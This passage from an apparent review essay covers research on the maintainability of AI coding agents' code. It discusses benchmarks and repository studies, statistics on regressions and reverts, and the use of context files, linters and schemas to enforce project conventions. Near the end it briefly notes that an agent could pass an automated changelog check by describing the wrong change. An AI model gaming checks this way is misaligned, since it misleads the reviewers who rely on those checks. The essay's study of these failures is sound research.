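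The prompts mostly lowered the starting level of design faults. Quality still got worse by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint on average, although with the anti-slop prompt GPT-5.4's code ended up cleaner than it began. Cost rose by 12.1%. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5 passed 18 checkpoints instead of 29, but each figure comes from a single run through the 36 problems, so some of the difference could be luck.

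### Months of changes to a human codebase

SlopCodeBench starts from nothing, whereas most agents work on code that people have already written. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, took 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python repositories, with an average of 233 days and 71 commits between the earlier version and the later one. The agents have to bring the earlier version to the point where it passes the later version's tests. (*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the published benchmark now has 226 tasks.)

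Each task takes up to 20 rounds. In each round, an "architect" agent reads the failing tests and writes at most five requirements. A "programmer" agent then changes the code to meet them but can't run the tests. The benchmark runs the tests, and the next round starts from the changed code, including any mistakes.

Let n(c) be the number of tests that version c passes, c₀ the starting version and c\* the target. The score for one round is

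a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c\*) − n(c₀)) if the code passes at least as many tests as at the start

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / n(c₀) if it passes fewer

If the starting version passes 50 tests and the target passes 100, then code that passes 80 scores 0.6, and code that passes only 40 scores −0.2. The overall score, EvoScore, is a weighted average over N rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ, for i from 1 to N

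A γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight, because code that is easy to maintain is expected to keep passing more tests as the work continues. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in each of three rounds and another scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Both get 0.6 with γ = 1, but the second gets 0.77 with γ = 2.

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight companies. Within each company, newer models always scored higher. But most models broke at least one working test in more than three quarters of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models avoided this in more than half.

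This shows that agents often damage working code over a long series of changes, but not that their earlier design choices caused the damage. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models. If each model were equally likely to go either way, at least 12 would show an increase about a quarter of the time. The researchers suggest that agents solve the easy requirements first and then use trial and error on the hard ones, which would produce more regressions even on clean code.

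Chen and colleagues also compared the structure of the agents' successful solutions with that of the human versions. Agents' code scored better than human code for 15 of the 20 models on Pylint, which checks matters such as naming and line length, but human code scored better than all 20 on the maintainability index, which is based partly on cyclomatic complexity. Agents also changed fewer lines, and the researchers conclude that people use the extra lines to structure the code better.

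Another possible explanation is that the programmer agent in the experiment was instructed to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope, which discourages refactoring. The human versions also contain everything the developers did in those months, including work that no test required. The result fits what SlopCodeBench found about agents patching existing functions, but it doesn't show what the same models would do if asked to keep the design in order.

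### Whether better models write more bloated code

If agents' code gets worse as it grows, better models might be expected to help. Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026), in *AI-Generated Smells*, argue the opposite, that more capable models write more bloated and more coupled code. (Coupled code has parts that depend heavily on one another.) They had five models solve 90 competitive programming problems and used a program to count code smells, which are features that often signal a design problem. The smell behind their claim is the overly long function:

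| Author of the code | Long functions, basic prompt | Long functions, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 11 | 13 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |
| Human programmers | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are too small to establish a general rule. The large Qwen model wrote four more long functions than the small one, which could easily be chance. With the basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a flagship model, wrote fewer than the small Qwen model. The researchers also note that weaker models often wrote short code because they failed to deal with the problem at all. A longer function may be better if it handles the difficult cases.

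They conclude that detailed prompting doesn't help, but the structured prompt was a poor test of this because it told models to put the core logic inside a single `solution` method, which encourages a long function.

The claim about coupling has even less support, because that part of the study used only one model, Qwen3-Coder 480B, and so can't show how coupling varies with capability. The model generated 20 programs from descriptions of five applications. The number of architectural smells was strongly correlated with the number of lines of code (the rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean identical orderings). But this counts smells per program, not per line, and longer programs have more room for them.

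SlopCodeBench provides a better check because it uses newer models and much larger programs. In its results, the pattern depends on the company. From GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5, average erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49 and verbosity from 0.50 to 0.32. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, erosion rose from 0.70 to 0.76 and verbosity from 0.43 to 0.48, and both measures also rose between Kimi's two versions. Across all 15 models, those that passed more checkpoints tended to have less erosion (a correlation of about −0.47), but without GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 the correlation is about 0.1. GPT-5.5 passed the most checkpoints and had the least eroded code, so a more capable model evidently doesn't have to write more bloated code.

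## Whether agent-written code makes later changes harder

If agents will maintain the code as well as write it, some human conventions may matter less. A person who finds two cluster counts in stdlib has to work out why there are two, but an agent can read both in seconds. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026), who works at OpenAI, describes how a small team there had the coding agent Codex write a product of about a million lines in five months, without typing any of the code themselves. He accepts that the code doesn't always match human stylistic preferences, as long as it is correct, maintainable and legible to later agents.

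Lopopolo reports that Codex copied the patterns it found, including poor ones, and that the team at first spent every Friday cleaning up its code. The team now prefers shared helper functions to newly written ones, much as stdlib's maintainers do. So even a codebase that only agents edit seems to need conventions, though they may not be the ones people would choose. This evidence comes from one young product at the company that sells the agent, and Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how such a codebase holds up over years.

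### Two versions of the same function

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested part of the objection by having agents continue from human code and from agent code. Their method, CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark task into two connected ones:

1. The researchers take the repository as it stood before the human fix and delete the bodies of the functions the task concerns. The names and parameters stay.
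2. A language model that can see the original code describes what each missing function should do, and an agent writes the functions from that description. The human version is simply the original code.
3. The agent's version must pass all the tests of existing behaviour and still fail all the tests for the benchmark issue. This keeps the two versions alike in everything the tests check.
4. The same model then attempts the original issue on each version, and the benchmark's usual tests decide whether it succeeded.

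The starting pool was 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-Bench Pro and FeatBench, a set of requests for new features. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 each ran once per version of each task, using the same agent software.

Many tasks dropped out at the third step. The appendix lists results for 754 tasks with MiniMax and 704 with GLM, a little over half the pool, and 406 tasks were usable for all four models. This table shows how many percentage points each model lost or gained on those 406 tasks when it built on agent code. The task counts for the first three benchmarks and the last row were calculated from the published percentages.

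| Tasks | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All four benchmarks | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

Together, the models solved 51% of the tasks on human code and 46% on agent code. The largest drop was GLM's on SWE-Bench Pro, where it solved 117 tasks on human code and 83 on agent code, a difference of 13.1 points. GPT-5 solved 187 tasks either way, so the effect isn't universal.

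The results from the smaller task sets are unreliable. Claude's gain on FeatBench is one task out of 16, and GPT-5's loss there is two tasks. Results on the larger sets also depend on which tasks are included. On all 215 SWE-bench Verified tasks that were usable for Claude, its loss was 1.4 points instead of 5.1.

The same 406 tasks divided by type look like this:

| Type of task | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 | Average |
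|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 210 | −7.6 | +0.5 | −3.8 | −5.2 | −4.1 |
| New feature | 104 | −2.9 | −2.9 | −15.4 | −3.9 | −6.3 |
| Refactoring | 70 | −7.1 | +2.9 | −15.7 | −12.9 | −8.2 |
| Feature and refactoring | 22 | −4.6 | 0.0 | −18.2 | −4.6 | −6.8 |

Refactoring suffered most overall, which is plausible because it depends heavily on how the existing code is built. However, this pattern comes mainly from GLM and MiniMax. Claude lost slightly more on bug fixes than on refactoring, and GPT-5 did better on agent code when refactoring.

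Patel and colleagues then looked at all the usable results for each model, about 2,500 pairs of runs. The outcomes differed in 454 pairs. The agent solved the issue only on human code in 292 of these (64.3%) and only on agent code in 162.

Even on identical code, an agent that attempts the same task twice will sometimes succeed once and fail once. The agent ran only once on each version, so some of the 454 differences must be due to luck, which should favour each version about equally. A split as uneven as 292 to 162 in favour of human code would be very unlikely by luck alone. If luck explains all 162 wins for agent code, it probably explains a similar number of wins for human code. That leaves about 130 pairs, or one in twenty, where the human version really helped.

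### What predicted a failure on agent code

To find out what distinguished the two groups, Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the 405 pairs with complete data. If P is the probability that only the human version led to a solution, the model is

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each x is a measured feature of the pair. The model also allows for differences between benchmarks and between language models. The odds ratio for a feature is e raised to its β, the factor by which the odds P/(1 − P) change when that feature rises by one unit. A ratio above 1 means the feature favours the human version.

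| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restored functions, agent minus human** | | | |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 | 0.779 |
| Cognitive complexity | 1.00 | 0.67–1.48 | 0.981 |
| Halstead volume | 1.03 | 0.69–1.53 | 0.885 |
| Logical lines of code | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 | 0.780 |
| Changed input checks or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15–2.92 | 0.011 |
| **Code after the second task, agent-based minus human-based** | | | |
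| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.71 | 0.38–1.31 | 0.271 |
| Cognitive complexity | 0.97 | 0.69–1.37 | 0.866 |
| Halstead volume | 0.93 | 0.69–1.25 | 0.615 |
| Logical lines of code | 1.88 | 1.02–3.46 | 0.042 |
| **Other features** | | | |
| Overlap in files edited | 0.77 | 0.58–1.01 | 0.061 |
| Overlap in functions edited | 1.22 | 0.93–1.60 | 0.144 |
| Other three models' success on the task | 1.42 | 1.12–1.78 | 0.003 |

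(Cognitive complexity penalises nested branches, and Halstead volume depends on the number of operators and operands.)

The odds ratio in the row for input checks and error handling is 1.83. If the human version won 60% of the pairs in which the agent left this behaviour alone (odds of 1.5), it would win about 73% of the pairs in which the agent changed it (odds of about 2.7).

The other two significant features are less informative about the agent's first version. Starting from human code led to better results more often on easier tasks, perhaps because the agent tends to fail hard tasks from either version. Longer second patches were also associated with failure on agent code, but the agent may write more code because it is struggling.

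The whole model explains little of the variation (McFadden R² = 0.069). It also tests twelve features. Even if none had any effect, and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold, so a p-value of 0.011 is suggestive but not decisive.

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, assigned the label for changed checks. A person who could see the model's reasoning reviewed 50 of its labels and confirmed 48. A second model's labels gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70.

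### A missing error that fails a later test

An invented example shows how a changed check can survive the first set of tests and cause trouble later:

```python
# Human version
def port(config):
    return config["port"]

# Agent's version
def port(config):
    return config.get("port")
```

Every existing test supplies a port, so both versions pass. The next task is to use an environment variable when the settings contain no port, and the agent writes:

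```python
try:
    p = port(config)
except KeyError:
    p = int(os.environ["PORT"])
```

This works with the human version. In the agent's version, `port` returns `None` without raising an error, so the program never reads the environment variable. The same kind of defensive code hid the missing `AGE_YRS` field.

The real cases in CodeThread are similar. In a TypeScript project, the agent's restored code added a `disabled` property to a menu option, and clicking the option no longer opened its dialog. In the second task, the agent gave a new option the same property, and all nine of that task's tests failed. In a Go project, the original function stored the time of the latest heartbeat signal. The agent's version returned without storing it, so the date was empty in the later test.

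Patel and colleagues had the language model judge whether such a difference caused the failure in the 262 pairs where only the human version led to a solution and the agent's restored code differed from the original in more than style. The difference remained after the second task in 86% of these pairs, but the model attributed the failing test to it in only 54 (20.6%). It judged the failure unrelated in 195. Many of those failures may have occurred by chance, in a single run.

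These cases raise the question of whether CodeThread measures maintainability at all. A menu option that no longer opens its dialog is a bug in the first patch, which the second set of tests happens to expose. The bug shows a real risk in trusting the first set of tests, but it isn't evidence that the next agent found the code hard to understand or extend.

The comparison also favours human code in at least two ways. The original issue, its accepted fix and its tests were all written for the human version. If a model has memorised a fix from its training data, that fix will also suit the original function better than a rewritten version of the function.

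The descriptions may also have caused some of the differences. The printed example, for a function in the astronomy library Astropy, requires an error if two inputs have incompatible shapes, but none of its four implementation steps includes this check. If the original function has no check either, an agent that followed the description by adding one would count as having changed the behaviour.

In another way, the design probably understates the harm. The agents rewrote three or four functions per task on average, inside a structure that people had already chosen, so they couldn't put a feature in the wrong layer or spread a bad interface across a program. CodeThread also doesn't check whether the restored functions followed the project's conventions, so it can't show whether a broken convention makes the next change harder.

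### What complexity scores miss

Of the eight complexity and size measures in the regression, only the length of the second patch predicted the outcome. Erosion in SlopCodeBench, which relies on cyclomatic complexity, also had almost no correlation with success at the next checkpoint. A lower score on such measures, which some studies use to judge agents' code, is therefore weak grounds for expecting the next change to succeed more often, though it may be desirable for other reasons.

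The regression also doesn't prove that complexity is harmless. The intervals are wide, partly because the measures overlap so much that the model can hardly separate their effects. Two versions of three or four functions also can't differ as much as a tidy program and one with a 240-line `main()`.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, compared versions with much larger differences. They work at SonarSource, which sells the code analyser SonarQube, and used that tool's warnings to define clean code. They had agents make a messier copy of three codebases and a cleaner copy of three others, keeping the architecture and tested behaviour the same. In one pair, the clean version had 94 warnings and the messy one 2,825. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then tried each of 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 runs in all.

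The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code, which is effectively no difference. On clean code, however, it read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and went back 34% less often to files it had already edited.

Among the 27 tasks that touched code where the versions differed, the agent used fewer input tokens on the clean version in 16 and more in 11. One task in the Java library BCEL took 35% fewer input tokens after the cleanup split two huge functions into named helpers, because the agent could search for the right helper by name.

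This is the best support for the objection that agents don't need tidy code. But scores above 90% leave little room for improvement, and SonarQube's warnings come from general rules rather than a project's own conventions.

People will go on maintaining much of this code, but CodeThread didn't test human maintainers. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that did, part of an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. Others were then randomly assigned one of the resulting versions to extend without AI. Those given AI-assisted code didn't differ significantly from the rest in how long they took or in the quality of their code. But the trial ran in late 2024, when developers typically worked alongside a code-completion or chat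 assistant, so it can't establish whether people find it harder to change code that an agent wrote mostly alone.

### After the merge

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed real projects for longer than a two-step experiment can. He compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from people, opened between December 2024 and July 2025, and tracked the merged ones for 90 days. The merged shares below follow from his counts:

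| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% |

Only the figures for Codex and Devin differ significantly from the human figure, in opposite directions. Code added by agents also did about as well as code added by people on simple measures, such as over-long lines and "to do" markers. Kraishan concludes that the feared maintenance burden hasn't appeared, at least within 90 days in projects with more than 100 GitHub stars.

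The revert rates are rough because they are based on revert-style messages in later commits to each pull request's most-changed file. They could miss code rewritten without such a message or include reversals of other changes. Comparisons are also limited because most of the agents' pull requests came from projects with no human pull requests in the sample, and developers may give different agents different kinds of work.

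He also measured follow-up commits, and found a negligible difference in their number between Claude Code and people. Per 100 changed lines, Claude Code's median was much lower, at 0.5 against 5.3, but its median pull request was also much larger, with 495 changed lines against 52.

Size has a similar effect on the results of *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026). The study compared 74 Java projects that adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of adopting them, from six months before adoption to six months after. A program counted four kinds of architectural smell, such as circular dependencies between packages. The researchers then compared the change in the adopters with that in the other projects, so that any trend common to both groups would cancel out.

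Adopting agents lowered the number of smells per thousand lines by 6.7%, but this was because the amount of code grew by 12.8% while the number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%, p = 0.82). Larsen and Moghaddam rightly don't claim that agents improved the architecture.

Their null result is reassuring but imprecise. The 95% interval for the change in the number of smells runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%. The analysis program also failed on some of the largest projects, and six months is a short time for architecture to decay. Counting circular dependencies also wouldn't detect a duplicated helper or a price in the wrong unit. An earlier study they cite, by He, Miller and colleagues, found that code complexity rose by 41% and static-analysis warnings by 30% in projects that adopted Cursor. Both results can be true if agents write more complicated functions without adding bad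 dependencies between packages.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, measured how long merged lines last before somebody changes them, using 2,794 merged pull requests from 215 projects. When they gave each pull request equal weight, an agent-written line that had not yet been changed was 17% less likely than a human-written one to be modified at any given moment. The difference was no longer significant when they weighted every line equally, which lets a few huge pull requests dominate the result.

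The same researchers then tested how much such results depend on the method by analysing nearly the same code in 88 ways (*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). Across projects, Devin's code seemed to need changes sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses that treated every line as independent. Only 3 of the 22 still showed this after accounting for lines in the same project tending to change together. Xia and Miller found that agent code attracts more bug fixes, but Rahman and colleagues show on their own data that this result depends on how the software identifies which commits are fixes.

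Even a reliable survival figure would be hard to interpret, because developers change good code to add features and may leave bad code alone for fear of breaking it.

### The patches that never enter these studies

Studies of merged pull requests leave out the patches that reviewers rejected. Suppose an agent submits 100 patches and half are badly designed. If reviewers merge all the good ones and reject 40 of the 50 bad ones, only 10 of the 60 merged patches, or 17%, are badly designed. A study of the merged code could then find it about as good as human code, even though the agent's submissions as a whole were much worse and reviewers had spent hours rejecting the bad ones.

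Kraishan's table suggests that filtering by reviewers can affect measured revert rates. Projects merged 43% of Copilot's pull requests and 76% of people's, so reviewers had filtered Copilot's work far more heavily before he measured its revert rate. Some filtering also happens before a pull request is opened, where studies can't measure it. Rahman and colleagues note that Codex users typically review the result before opening a pull request, which could help explain why Codex has both the highest merge rate and the lowest revert rate.

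Reviewers and developers also repair patches before merging them. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged pull requests that their dataset attributed to agents and found that people had made substantial code changes in 28%, including 6% where people had written all the substantive code. People therefore wrote or revised some of the code that these studies count as agent code.

CodeThread has no reviewers, so its agent code is closer to what a project would get by merging any patch that passes the tests. Lopopolo's team doesn't require human review, so the reassuring results from reviewed projects may not apply to its codebase.

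## Supplying and enforcing conventions and schemas

A team can protect its conventions and schemas at three points. It can tell the agent the rule before the work starts, have a program check the patch, or have a person or another model review it. How well each works depends on the fault, as some of the earlier examples show:

| Fault | Telling the agent | Checking by program | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
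| No changelog entry in Jinja | Works if the agent reads the rule | Easy, by comparing the lists of changed files | Easy for anyone who knows the rule |
| A second way to count clusters in stdlib | "Reuse helpers" is easy to write, but the agent still has to find the helper | Finds copied text, but seldom the same job written differently | Depends on knowing that the helper exists |
| No recovery from damaged text in Tiktoken's new branch | The rule has to cover every call to the Rust encoder | Needs a test with damaged text | Hard, because the new lines look fine |
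| `age` instead of `AGE_YRS` | Works if the agent gets the real field names | Works if the check uses the real field names | Hard without seeing the data |
| Prices in cents read as euros | Works if somebody has written down the unit | Needs a known total or a type that includes the unit | Depends on knowing the unit |

### Working out what the rule is

Telling the agent a rule helps only if the rule is right, including its limits. RepoNorm, a method by He and colleagues for collecting a project's rules before any task begins, records each convention as n = (r, s, c, e), which stands for the rule, its scope, its condition and any exception. For example, "For new tests, use pytest" becomes the rule "use pytest", with files under `tests/` as the scope, adding a new test as the condition, and no exception. Without the condition, an agent might convert the old tests to pytest as well.

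Rules that exist only in code take more work, because the method has to infer them from examples. This is how it works out which of Jinja's list filters should return the "undefined" value for an empty list:

1. A language model reads the functions and notes what each does. It finds that `first` and `random` both return "undefined", although one catches a `StopIteration` error and the other an `IndexError`.
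2. The model proposes a rule that every filter that turns a list into a single value does the same.
3. An ordinary program lists the functions in `filters.py`. The model labels the ones it inspects as supporting the rule, contradicting it, irrelevant or unclear. `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` support it, while `sum` and `join` contradict it.
4. The model narrows the scope to filters that select an element from the list, and the check runs again. `sum` and `join` now fall outside the rule.

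The search for counterexamples in step 3 matters because a rule that is too broad can lead an agent to break correct code. An agent that followed the first version might change `sum`, and a web page would then show nothing instead of 0 as the total of an empty basket.

RepoNorm also avoids counting the same evidence twice. `min` and `max` share a helper function, so they don't count as two independent examples. If a question remains, the method can search the project's history, but it can't accept or reject a rule on history alone. In Jinja, developers once moved the asynchronous version of `first` into the same file as the ordinary one and kept the "undefined" result, which suggests that they wanted it.

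Each rule is accepted, rejected or marked for review. Accepted rules go into text files arranged by folder, so an agent editing `filters.py` can look up the rules for that file. The Jinja rule is labelled "observed", which is weaker than "required", because no document states it.

### What changed when agents had the rules

He and colleagues tested this on 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects. A set of 160 reference rules, which they compiled separately, served as the standard. The table compares each model without added guidance and with RepoNorm's files:

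| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicable rules followed | 65.6% → 72.6% | 63.9% → 68.7% | 57.6% → 63.4% |
| Rules on tests, documentation, changelogs, style and typing | 33.8% → 49.2% | 32.2% → 43.4% | 25.3% → 33.3% |
| Rules on behaviour and interfaces | 96.5% → 96.0% | 94.8% → 93.8% | 87.6% → 90.3% |
| Tasks that passed all functional tests | 59.5% → 68.6% | 44.6% → 52.1% | 30.6% → 36.4% |
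| Tasks that passed every test and every rule check | 4 → 10 | 3 → 6 | 1 → 2 |

The paper reports that overall compliance rose by 7.42% to 10.77% relative to the starting level, which is a gain of 4.7 to 7.1 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain comes from the rules in the second row, such as Jinja's changelog rule. Behaviour had little room to improve, and the small changes there could be due to chance.

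The agents also passed more functional tests, but none of these gains was statistically significant. DeepSeek gained the most, at 11 tasks, with a p-value of 0.052 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.575 after. Each agent ran only once per task, so the study can't show whether knowing the rules also helps agents write working code.

A third group of runs used CodeWiki, which generates general documentation about a repository. DeepSeek passed 7.4 percentage points more tasks with it than without, close to its gain from RepoNorm, but its compliance with the rules hardly changed. Agents evidently don't learn a project's rules for contributions from a description of how its code works.

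RepoNorm's own rules are mostly accurate but far from complete. GPT-6 Astra judged 258 of 300 sampled rules correct (86% precision), counting a rule as wrong if any part of it was wrong. Two people rechecked 140 rules from this and a second sample. They agreed with each other on 126, and the model matched them on 114 of those. The accepted rules fully covered only 35 of the 160 reference rules (21.88%) and partly covered another 28.

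The second sample came from a less cautious version, in which another model reviewed the doubtful rules and accepted many of them. This version fully covered 84 of the 160, but precision fell to about 75%. The average project then had about 448 rules, of which roughly 110 would contain an error, compared with about 20 of 142 in the cautious version. He and colleagues didn't give the larger set to coding agents, so it is unclear whether the extra coverage would be worth the extra mistakes.

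Even the cautious set increased the agents' token use by about a third and the time they took by about a quarter.

### Whether agents follow context files

Developers more often give agents their rules in a context file, which most agent software loads at the start of a session. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OCTOBENCH*, tested how well eight models follow such files, along with other sources of instructions such as the system prompt. The benchmark has 217 tasks with an average of 33 yes-or-no checks each, and three language models judge the results. This table shows the share of tasks in which the agent followed every applicable rule from the context file, in three kinds of agent software:

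| Model | `CLAUDE.md`, Claude Code | `AGENTS.md`, Kilo | `AGENTS.md`, Droid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.4% | 91.7% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.0% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.9% | 82.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 73.6% | 82.5% | 72.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69.0% | 76.3% | 88.7% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 66.3% | 72.1% | 64.3% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 60.4% | 87.5% | 71.9% |

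Compliance with individual rules was between 89% and 99%. That is much better than in SWE-CC, where agents broke about a third of the applicable policies even when a local file contained all of them. One reason may be that Ding and colleagues chose rules with clear answers, such as the order of imports. Another may be that agents in SWE-CC had to open the file themselves, which Kimi K2.5 often didn't do. The last two columns are less certain because the researchers built only 25 of the tasks mainly around an `AGENTS.md` file.

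Across all sources of instructions, the models passed 80% to 86% of the checks but passed every check in only 10% to 28% of tasks. If an agent had an independent 86% chance of passing each of 33 checks, it would pass them all less than 1% of the time, so the failures must cluster in some tasks. Most models followed instructions less well in longer sessions, though Claude Opus 4.5 did not.

Ding and colleagues then wrote 32 tasks in which two sources contradicted each other. When the user's request conflicted with the context file, the models followed the request in 67% to 96% of cases. Xu and Wu found that agents mostly follow the file when it conflicts with the existing code. These results suggest that models roughly prioritize the request, then the file, then the code. That order is reasonable if the user knows the convention and wants an exception, but a user who has never heard of the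 convention can override it by accident.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether context files help agents complete tasks. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects that had their own context files. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder.

The agents followed the files' instructions about tools. They used uv, a program that manages Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't, though projects that mention uv are also more likely to use it, which could explain part of the difference. But the files made no significant difference to the share of tasks solved. Developer-written files raised it by 2.4% on average (p = 0.21), while model-generated files lowered it slightly. The model-generated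 files also raised costs by 20% to 23%, because agents ran more tests and read more files.

This is weak evidence against writing conventions down, because the study measured success by tests. If a file had led an agent to use a project's own error messages or reuse a helper, the pass rate would probably have stayed the same. Gloaguen and colleagues themselves recommend limiting these files to specific requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere in the repository.

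### Whether context files match the code

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* checked two kinds of statement in 3,602 context files: where files and folders are, and which parts of the code may import which. The statements about location were nearly always right. The checking program couldn't find 5.3% of the 41,090 paths, and after reviewing a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that 2.2% were real errors. The rate for README files in the same projects was similar, at 3.5%. Developers fixed 61% of the mentions of paths that went out of date, mostly in the same commit that moved the code.

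The import rules were less accurate. Of the 184, 33 were already broken when written, and many of those describe a goal rather than the current code. One file forbids importing the interface library MUI because "we are actively removing it", and the code had 132 such imports when the rule appeared and 74 at the end of the study. Another forbids `encoding/json` in a project's business code, which imported it in 107 places at both times. The MUI rule at least gives an agent a reason for the mismatch. A rule like the `encoding/json` one would be clearer if it listed the old files that don't yet comply and required new code to comply.

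Context files therefore seem to be most accurate in the parts that help agents least. Gloaguen and colleagues found that repository overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner. Agents do act on rules, but nearly one in five import rules was false when written. The two studies looked at different projects, and rules about imports may be less accurate than other rules, such as those about naming.

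### What a program can check

A linter that runs on every patch enforces a rule even if the agent never read it. ESLint, a linter for JavaScript, has a `no-restricted-imports` setting that reports any import of a forbidden module, and some projects already use it to enforce the import rules in their context files.

Many rules are too vague for a program to check. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* examined 357 sentences containing an import rule, and only 176 were precise enough. Turning a sentence into a check can also introduce errors. The program reported that 51 rules were already broken when they were written, but human review confirmed only 33. The other 18 were mostly cases where the structured version of the rule left out an exception or got the sentence's meaning wrong. In a sample of 40 rules that seemed to hold, the program had missed a violation in five.

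Existing violations also make conventions harder to enforce. If a team turned on a strict check against importing `encoding/json`, every patch would fail because of the 107 old imports. The check would have to record those and reject only new ones.

Two systems try to automate writing checks. In *ContextCov*, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, writes them from a repository's context file. For example, the instruction "NEVER use npm run compile" becomes a filter that blocks the command. The agent tries each check on sample cases and revises it if it raises false alarms, and developers can edit the result. When an architectural rule depends on meaning, the system writes reviewer guidelines instead of a program.

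*TellOnce* (2026) turns a developer's corrections into rules for later tasks and sorts the rules into four groups. A program checks simple rules, and a language model checks those that need interpretation. Clear rules without a reliable check remain as advice to the agent, and the system sets ambiguous ones aside. Before enabling a check, the system generates examples that obey the rule, break it or fall outside it. A separate call to a language model labels these examples without seeing the intended answers. The system enables the check only if the labels match those answers and the check gives the right result on every example. For the Jinja rule, an example with `sum` should expose a check that applies too widely.

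Some conventions are hard to check because they have exceptions. A linter rule forbidding argument checks such as `isInteger` in stdlib's base packages would have flagged the redundant checks in `sliceGraphemeClusters`, but a base function might need `isInteger` for its calculation.

Work can also pass a check while missing the point of the rule. He and colleagues wrote 341 patches that each deliberately broke a rule, and their programs caught 302. The 39 they missed all had misleading documentation, because the programs checked only whether the documentation had changed, not whether it was true. An agent could similarly pass a changelog check by describing the wrong change.

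### Five ways to catch a wrong field name

In the invented shop, the agent's code and its test both use the name `age` for a field that is named `AGE_YRS` in the real data. Catching this mismatch requires getting the real name from a source other than the agent's guess.

The simplest way for an agent to get the schema right is to look at the data first. If it reads the column names before it writes any code, as DeepSeek V3.1 did in Roig's first task, it will see that the age column is called `AGE_YRS`. A team that can't give an agent real customer data can give it the same columns filled with invented customers.

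**Generated types** help when the agent can't see the data at all. A tool reads the database's schema and writes a matching class:

```python
@dataclass
class Customer:
    AGE_YRS: int

def average_age(customers: list[Customer]):
    return sum(c.age for c in customers) / len(customers)
```

A type checker rejects `c.age` before the program runs, because `Customer` has no such field. It also rejects a test customer written as `Customer(age=30)`, so the test can no longer contain the same mistake. This works only if the class comes from the database, because an agent that writes the class itself will probably call the field `age` again. The class also has to replace the dictionary, because type checkers may allow `row.get("age", 0)` even when they know the dictionary's fields.

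**Strict access**, with `row["age"]` instead of `row.get("age")`, wouldn't make the agent's test fail, but it would crash the program at the first real customer's row. Even if that happened after release, a crash would be easier to notice than a wrong average.

**Runtime validation** compares each record with a schema as it enters the program. If the schema requires a field called `age`, every real customer fails the check and the team hears about it at once. An optional field removes this protection. Pydantic, a popular Python library for validation, ignores unknown fields by default, so this code runs without complaint:

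```python
class Customer(BaseModel):
    age: int = 0

Customer(**{"AGE_YRS": 30}).age    # 0
```

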